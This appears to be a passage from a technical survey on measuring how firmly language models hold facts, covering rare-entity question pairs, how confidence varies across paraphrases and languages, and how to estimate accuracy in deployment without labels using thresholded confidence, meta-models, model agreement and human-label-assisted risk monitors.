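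To separate the two, *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 283,455 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The questions in a pair have the same wording and four options, but one names a common entity and the other a rare one, and each has its own correct option. For example, a pair might ask where each of two tram models operated.

The study classed an entity as common if it had more than 185 recorded relationships in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and as rare if it had fewer than 107. Common entities averaged 628 relationships and rare ones 76. In random samples of 1,000 entities, about 620 counted as rare, so the rare group includes ordinary database entries as well as obscure ones.

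All 14 models in the main robustness test were less accurate on rare entities than on common ones, by 6 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.94% on common entities and 86.54% on rare ones. This is good evidence that frequency itself matters, although the pairs aren't perfectly matched. The correct option differs within each pair, so the wrong options could be more plausible for one entity than for the other.

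Zong and colleagues then used uncertainty to decide which results to trust. An answer's uncertainty counts as high if it is above that model's average:

| Uncertainty | Right option chosen | Wrong option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Robust knowledge | False belief or misleading options: ask again |
| High | Vague memory or lucky guess: ask again | No knowledge |

When a model is asked again, it sees each option as a separate statement and has to say whether it is true or false. It gets credit only if it judges all four correctly. These are the accuracies before and after this second round:

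| Model | Common, first round | Common, after second | Rare, first round | Rare, after second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.94% | 79.85% | 86.54% | 55.94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.78% | 71.00% | 72.76% | 38.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.74% | 72.23% | 69.09% | 55.04% |

GPT-4o lost 14 points on common entities and 31 on rare ones. Zong and colleagues conclude that models hold rare facts less firmly, but the design of the second round could produce much of this difference.

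The second round is harder for any fact. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets all four right only 66% of the time if its errors are independent. The model can be sure of the right option and still fail by misjudging a wrong one.

The procedure also probably puts more of the right answers about rare entities through this harder test. GPT-4o's average uncertainty was 28.41 for common entities and 45.81 for rare ones, and the cut-off was near the overall average of 37.11. The facts in both groups could be equally likely to fail and still produce the losses in the table. This would happen if 30% of the right answers about common entities and 71% of those about rare ones were rechecked, half of the rechecked answers in each group failed, and rechecking wrong answers gained no points. Putting every question through the second round would show how much of the difference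 is real.

Zong and colleagues also measured uncertainty differently across models. For open-weight models, they used the perplexity of the whole correct statement, including the entity's name, so an unfamiliar name raises perplexity even if the model is certain of the fact. For the GPT models, they used stated uncertainty. After the second round, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks nearly as good as GPT-4o on rare entities, but that comparison means little because the two models' answers were selected for rechecking by different measures.

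Uncertainty was more clearly useful for choosing test questions. Among the questions about rare entities, Zong and colleagues kept those that at least three of six open-weight models got wrong, and dropped the 20% with the lowest uncertainty. This left 81,136 questions, of which GPT-4o answered 70% correctly. In a sample checked by experts, filtering by uncertainty helped remove questions that were faulty or gave away the answer in their wording.

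### The same fact in other words

A model that firmly holds a fact should be about equally confident in it however someone phrases it. Early results fell far short of this. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" in a correct answer raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. The paper proposes adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer. Semantic entropy later did much the same with sampled answers.

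In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's confidence varies across paraphrases of a statement. They tested Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters on true and false statements, for example that Victor Hugo was born in France or that he was born in China. Another language model wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, and about eight remained after the researchers removed duplicates and paraphrases that changed the meaning. A probe trained on the original statements then used the tested model's hidden states to estimate how likely each version was to be true.

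The probe's confidence hardly changed across paraphrases of many facts, but for many others it varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 and a few near 0.7. These values are extreme for a scale from 0 to 1. If the probe gave four of eight paraphrases a confidence of 0 and the other four 1, the standard deviation would be 0.53. A value of 0.7 is possible only with two paraphrases, one near 0 and the other near 1.

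This instability barely affected the usual test results. Mahaut and colleagues made ten versions of the test set by randomly choosing a paraphrase of every item, then measured how well each confidence method ranked the items. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across confidence thresholds, the share of items above the threshold that are correct and the share of all correct items that fall above it. The largest standard deviation of any method was about three percentage points, for a probe that predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly. Paraphrasing can raise confidence in one fact and lower it in another, so the changes largely cancel out across thousands of items. The same may be true of the tests by Bakman and colleagues, in which typos and earlier chat messages made little difference to most scores.

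The unstable confidence could come from the probe instead of the model. Mahaut and colleagues used only the probe to measure how confidence varied for individual facts, and the probe was not trained on paraphrases. The ProbeDrift experiments showed that probes can fail on text unlike their training data, even when other evidence shows the model's answers are still predictable. To find out whether the model's knowledge is unstable, an experimenter would also need to check whether its answers change with the wording.

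Translation provides another test. Mahaut and colleagues translated the statements into French and Polish and compared the probe's confidence with its confidence in the English versions. These are the rank correlations for some of the models:

| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral (47B) | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.58 |

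The larger models were more consistent, and every model was less consistent in Polish, which probably made up less of their training data. Changing the language may also matter more than changing the temperature. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) repeatedly extracted as many facts as possible from models. When only the temperature varied, the runs produced about 11,900 facts on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,200. When the language varied, the average was about 30,100 and the standard deviation 31,300. These figures don't show whether the runs produced the same facts.

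Evidence on newer models mostly concerns the wording of the request for confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on each of 100 questions, using two wordings of the request. The correlation between the two sets of numbers was 0.84 to 0.88, so questions that got high confidence under one wording usually did under the other. The test didn't rephrase the questions, and a high correlation doesn't show that the numbers stayed the same, since the correlation would be 1 even if one wording lowered every confidence by 0.2.

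Confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the fact. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that chat models report higher confidence in an answer presented as their own than in an identical one presented as the user's. Comparing how firmly a model holds two facts therefore requires keeping the prompt format and the supposed source of the answer the same for both.

Ordinary paraphrases may also be too easy a test. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) prompts a language model to make a question's wording confusing while keeping its meaning, for example with double negatives, nested clauses or archaic language. A model's answer could stay the same across eight natural paraphrases and still change under one of these confusing versions.

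## Estimating accuracy on new questions without answer labels

Once a model is in use, usually nobody grades its answers to new questions, but the operator still wants to know whether accuracy has fallen. The operator has to estimate this from a set of older questions with known answers, the new questions, and the model's answers and confidence scores for both.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new questions. If the confidences are calibrated on those questions, their average equals the accuracy. But calibration on the old questions doesn't guarantee calibration on the new ones. In the *CALIBER* results, average confidence probably fell much less than accuracy on the harder question set.

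Rescaling the confidences first, using labelled questions, doesn't reliably fix this. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) used some MMLU exam subjects to choose a temperature, then applied it to others. The average error of the accuracy estimate fell from 8.4 to 3.9 points for OPT-6.7B but rose from 5.1 to 14.1 for LLaMA-13B. Estimating accuracy by averaging scores also requires scores between 0 and 1, which rules out entropies and log-probabilities.

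### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) replaces the average with a count. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the labelled questions, and the operator measures its accuracy, say 70%.
2. The operator finds the threshold $t$ that 70% of the confidence scores on these questions exceed.
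3. The model answers the new questions, and the operator computes the same score for each answer.
4. The share of new scores above $t$ is the estimated accuracy. If 90 of 200 new answers exceed it, the estimate is 45%.

With only 200 new answers, chance alone adds a margin of about seven points either way, even if the method works perfectly.

The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. It only has to let through as many wrong answers as it leaves out right ones. For $n$ answers, the error of the estimate is exactly

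$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = \frac{(\text{wrong answers above } t) - (\text{right answers below } t)}{n}$$

Step 2 makes this zero on the labelled questions. ATC assumes that it stays close to zero on the new ones. Confident errors can break that assumption, as in the last row of this example:

| 200 questions | Right, above $t$ | Wrong, above $t$ | Right, below $t$ | Wrong, below $t$ | Estimate | Accuracy |
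|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 120 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70% | 70% |
| New, still balanced | 75 | 15 | 15 | 95 | 45% | 45% |
| New, more confident errors | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 45% | 30% |

The last row could describe questions about popular misconceptions, or about offices whose holders have changed since training. The operator sees 90 scores above the threshold and 110 below it in both of the last two rows, so they can't tell from the scores which row is true. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data changed.

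Unlike average confidence, ATC's estimate is unaffected when a model is overconfident in the same way on the old and new questions, because the threshold moves with the scores. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the estimate depends only on how the score orders the answers. ATC loses this advantage if the scale of the scores changes between the old questions and the new ones, for example because the new answers are longer.

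The score also needs many distinct values. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 90 of 100 answers and 50% in the other ten, and 60 of the answers are right. ATC needs a threshold with 60% of the answers above it, but the closest one has 90% above it, so the estimate would be 30 points too high even on the labelled questions. Verbalized confidence is therefore a poor choice for ATC, and so is semantic entropy when many answers score exactly zero.

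### Learning from many sets of questions

ATC takes its threshold from one labelled set, whereas Fu and colleagues used many labelled sets to learn how the whole distribution of scores relates to accuracy. They recorded each dataset's scores at evenly spaced percentiles, 20 for each MMLU subject and 100 for each other dataset. They then trained a small "meta-model" to predict accuracy from this profile of scores. The simplest of their three meta-models finds the three labelled datasets with the most similar profiles and bases its prediction on their accuracies.

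One part of the study covered 13 closed-book question-answering datasets, which makes it a direct test on factual recall. The researchers graded answers by word overlap (F1, out of 100) and tested each meta-model on datasets that it had not seen in training. These are the average errors in points:

| Model | Average F1 | Best meta-model | Average F1 of training datasets as the guess | ATC | Graded answers that do about as well as the meta-model |
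|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 23.7 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 31.8 | 16 |
| LLaMA-13B | 29.3 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 31.8 | 8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 17.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 32.2 | 16 |
| OPT-13B | 19.3 | 5.8 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 16 |

ATC's estimates had a larger average error than guessing an F1 of zero for every dataset, which would have given an error equal to the average F1. The experiment's design probably explains part of this. The researchers computed a separate ATC estimate from each training dataset and averaged the results, although the training datasets could differ greatly from the new one. The confidence score was the log-probability of the whole answer, which depends on the answer's length. F1 also gives partial credit, while ATC is designed for answers that are either right or wrong. The result shows that ATC can fail badly when applied across unrelated tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how ATC would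 perform when one stream of questions changes gradually.

The meta-models were much better, but an operator could match them by grading 8 to 16 answers. The meta-models' estimates were also too coarse for choosing between prompts. Across all the datasets, including multiple-choice ones, the prompts a meta-model picked improved on an average prompt by only 15.6% as much as the best prompts did.

### Agreement between models

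Another group of methods compares several models, starting from the observation that a model's accuracy on old questions often predicts its accuracy on new ones. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and on 15 other datasets. Within some groups of models, performance on SQuAD accurately predicted average performance on the other 15 datasets.

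The prediction depended on how the researchers had adapted the models to the task. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model given examples only in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. An operator therefore needs the trend for models adapted the same way as their own, and measuring it directly would require labelled new questions.

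Agreement-on-the-line avoids the labels by measuring how often two models give the same answer. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, explain that when accuracy follows a straight line, agreement between pairs of models often follows the same one:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

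$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the relationship straighter.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of the old questions and 69% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 69% and 50%. On the stretched scale, the first pair's agreement falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the second's from 0.5 to 0, so $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$. If a model has 80% accuracy on the old questions, its accuracy on this scale is 0.84. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.34, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 63% on the new questions.

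This works only if the models' errors differ enough. Models that make the same mistakes keep agreeing as their accuracy falls, so the estimate is too high. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of two small language models on SQuAD and compared ways of making the copies differ. When each copy started with a different random output layer, the estimates for questions about Amazon reviews had an average relative error of 6.3%. The error was 10.3% when the copies differed only in the order of their training data, and 16.2% when they trained on different subsets. The method also requires accuracy to follow a line, which it doesn't for some datasets, such as SearchQA.

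Large language models often share errors even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers, so errors could become more correlated as models improve.

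*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a test of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Two models that both answered the same 60% of questions correctly and chose the same wrong option on 87% of the rest would agree on 95% of the questions, 35 points more than their accuracy.

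Agreement between models can estimate accuracy very well when models make different errors. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority answer had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. One model agreed with the majority 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time. Agreement may be less reliable for factual questions, because models trained on the same mistaken text have a reason to give the same wrong answer.

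### Entropy Sentinel

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates accuracy using only the token probabilities from one ordinary answer to each question, which avoids the compute needed to run several models. It calculates an entropy from the 20 most probable tokens at each step, then summarises the whole answer in 17 numbers, including the mean, maximum, percentiles and sum of the entropies, and several scores based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens. A classifier trained on graded answers converts these numbers into a probability that the answer is right. The estimated accuracy for a group of answers is the average of these probabilities.

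They tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten science and mathematics benchmarks. For the main results, they used ten of the 17 numbers and trained the classifier on one easy benchmark, GSM8K, and one hard one, OlympiadBench. The classifier's mean error on the other eight benchmarks ranged from 0.03 for Phi-3.5-mini to 0.15 for GPT-OSS 20B. When they trained it on two benchmarks of medium difficulty instead, the range was 0.09 to 0.19.

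The choice of training questions mattered more than the design of the classifier. Across many versions of the classifier, the median error was 0.20 to 0.27 with one training benchmark and 0.06 to 0.16 with four. Training groups of only hard benchmarks did worst, probably because they contained too few right answers for the classifier to learn from.

ATC did at least as well with a good score. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro applied it separately to each of the 17 numbers. These are median errors across the nine models:

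| Method | All training groups | Easy and hard | Two medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, maximum token entropy | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| ATC, probability of the whole answer | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Entropy Sentinel's classifier | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ATC, mean token entropy | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| ATC, perplexity | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The best ATC score matched the classifier on the easy-and-hard pair and beat it overall. But the researchers found that score by comparing all 17 on the test results. An operator who had picked perplexity in advance would have had twice the error. The classifier can also learn from marks on a continuous scale, whereas ATC needs answers marked either right or wrong.

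An operator could match an error of 0.08 by grading a small random sample of answers. At 50% accuracy, grading $n$ answers gives an average error of about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, so 25 answers are enough to reach 0.08, and about nine to reach 0.13. The automatic estimate is therefore most useful when the operator wants to track many groups of questions, such as hundreds of topics every week, and can't grade 25 answers in each.

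### Good estimates for groups, poor ones for single answers

For the classifier, the error of a group estimate was almost unrelated to how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones within the group, as measured by AUROC. AUROC accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in error with the easy-and-hard training pair and 9.7% with the medium pair. Some estimates were accurate even with an AUROC close to 0.5.

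Averaging explains how this is possible. Suppose the predicted probability for each answer is typically off by 0.3, but is too high as often as it is too low. Over 400 answers, these errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by 0.015. The same errors still distort the ranking of individual answers. A shared bias doesn't cancel. If every probability is 0.2 too high, the estimated accuracy for the group is 20 percentage points too high, however many answers it includes.

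The classifier must still distinguish one group from another. It could do this by detecting that a benchmark is hard, since models tend to be less certain throughout their answers to hard problems. It could then estimate the benchmark's accuracy without identifying which problems the model got wrong. In that case, an operator could use the estimates to decide which topics need attention, but not which answers to withhold. The method would also miss a fall in accuracy if the model remained as certain in its answers as before.

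### Conversations and factual questions

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried the method on conversations, where answers aren't simply right or wrong. GPT-5.4 Mini scored each reply from 1 to 10. They trained a version of the classifier on ten categories of conversation and used it to predict the average score in the eleventh, repeating this until each category had been held out once.

Predicted and actual marks were closely related for only four of the nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. Even the high correlations are uncertain because each is based on only 11 categories. For example, Gemma 3 4B's correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.94. The researchers also adjusted each prediction for the average of its training categories, so the correlations measure how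 well the method orders the categories, not whether it predicts the right mark.

Good results on the science benchmarks didn't guarantee good results on conversations. Ministral 3 3B had a mean error of 0.07 on the benchmarks with the easy-and-hard training pair, but a correlation of −0.22 on conversations. Sums of entropy over the answer were among the most useful numbers on the benchmarks, while averages and upper percentiles were better on conversations. An operator would need to check the method on their own model and kind of traffic.

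The ten benchmarks mostly test reasoning rather than recall. Their answers contain long chains of steps, which give the classifier hundreds of entropies to summarise. A factual answer of two or three tokens has too few entropies to form much of a distribution, so most of the 17 numbers would be nearly the same. The good results may therefore not carry over to short factual answers.

The closed-book experiment by Fu and colleagues is a closer match. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (Wang, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with five language models and 13 open-ended tasks from the same larger collection. ATC's estimates were off by 31 to 41 points, and those of the best meta-model for each language model were off by 4 to 6. Guessing the average score on the labelled tasks was off by 6 to 9 points, so the best meta-models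 improved on it by only 1.4 to 3.2 points.

Both studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters and compared different tasks. Neither tested a shift from common facts to rarer or more recent ones, which is the change an operator of a factual question-answering system is most likely to face. One simple test would be to set an ATC threshold on TriviaQA and compare its accuracy estimate for SimpleQA with the graded accuracy.

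### Adding a few human labels

An operator may need only an alarm when accuracy falls, not an exact estimate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor that needs no new labels. It samples several versions of a classifier's last layer and raises an alarm if they disagree with the original classifier unusually often. They designed it to ignore changes in the data that don't reduce accuracy, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data changes. They tested it on images and medical records, not on language models.

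Human graders remove the need for such assumptions. They can also catch outdated facts, provided they use current references. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of human labels with many automatic ones. In their question-answering test, a second language model answered the same questions as the monitored model, and its answers served as provisional labels. An automatic "error" was therefore a disagreement between the two models. The estimated error rate is

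$$\hat R = \eta\,D_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(E_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,D_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the rate of disagreement, $E$ is the true error rate on the questions with human labels, and $\eta$ controls how much weight the automatic labels get.

Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of 1,500 unlabelled questions. On 100 questions with human labels, they disagree on 18, but the monitored model is wrong on 30. With $\eta=1$, the estimated error rate is 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.18, or 32%. On the labelled questions, the disagreement rate is 12 percentage points below the error rate, mostly because the models share mistakes, and the formula adds this difference to the 20%. On average, the estimate is right however bad the second model is. If the second model's answers are useless, the best $\eta$ is zero, and the estimate is based only on the human labels.

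The monitor tracks the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the old error rate plus a tolerance that the operator chooses. If the true average never exceeds the old rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, regardless of how the questions change. The operator also chooses $\delta$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 25% by default.

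The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which matters because an operator checks repeatedly. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently on each of 100 days, would raise at least one false alarm 99% of the time. The new method's bounds hold at every step simultaneously, which makes them wider and delays real alarms. The guarantee also requires the questions with human labels to be a random sample of current traffic, and it does not limit missed alarms.

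In the question-answering test, the monitored model was Qwen2-VL-2B, and each step included one question with a human label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when the monitor used human labels alone, so the 15 unlabeled questions per step saved about 30 human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

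Much of the delay in raising an alarm comes from averaging the error rate over the whole period since launch. Suppose the error rate jumps from 20% to 40% and the tolerance is five percentage points. If the jump comes after 200 steps, the average passes 25% about 67 steps later. If it comes after 2,000 steps, the average takes about 667 steps to pass 25%. Reaching statistical certainty takes further steps in both cases. An operator could restart the average every month to shorten the delay, but would then have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the months.
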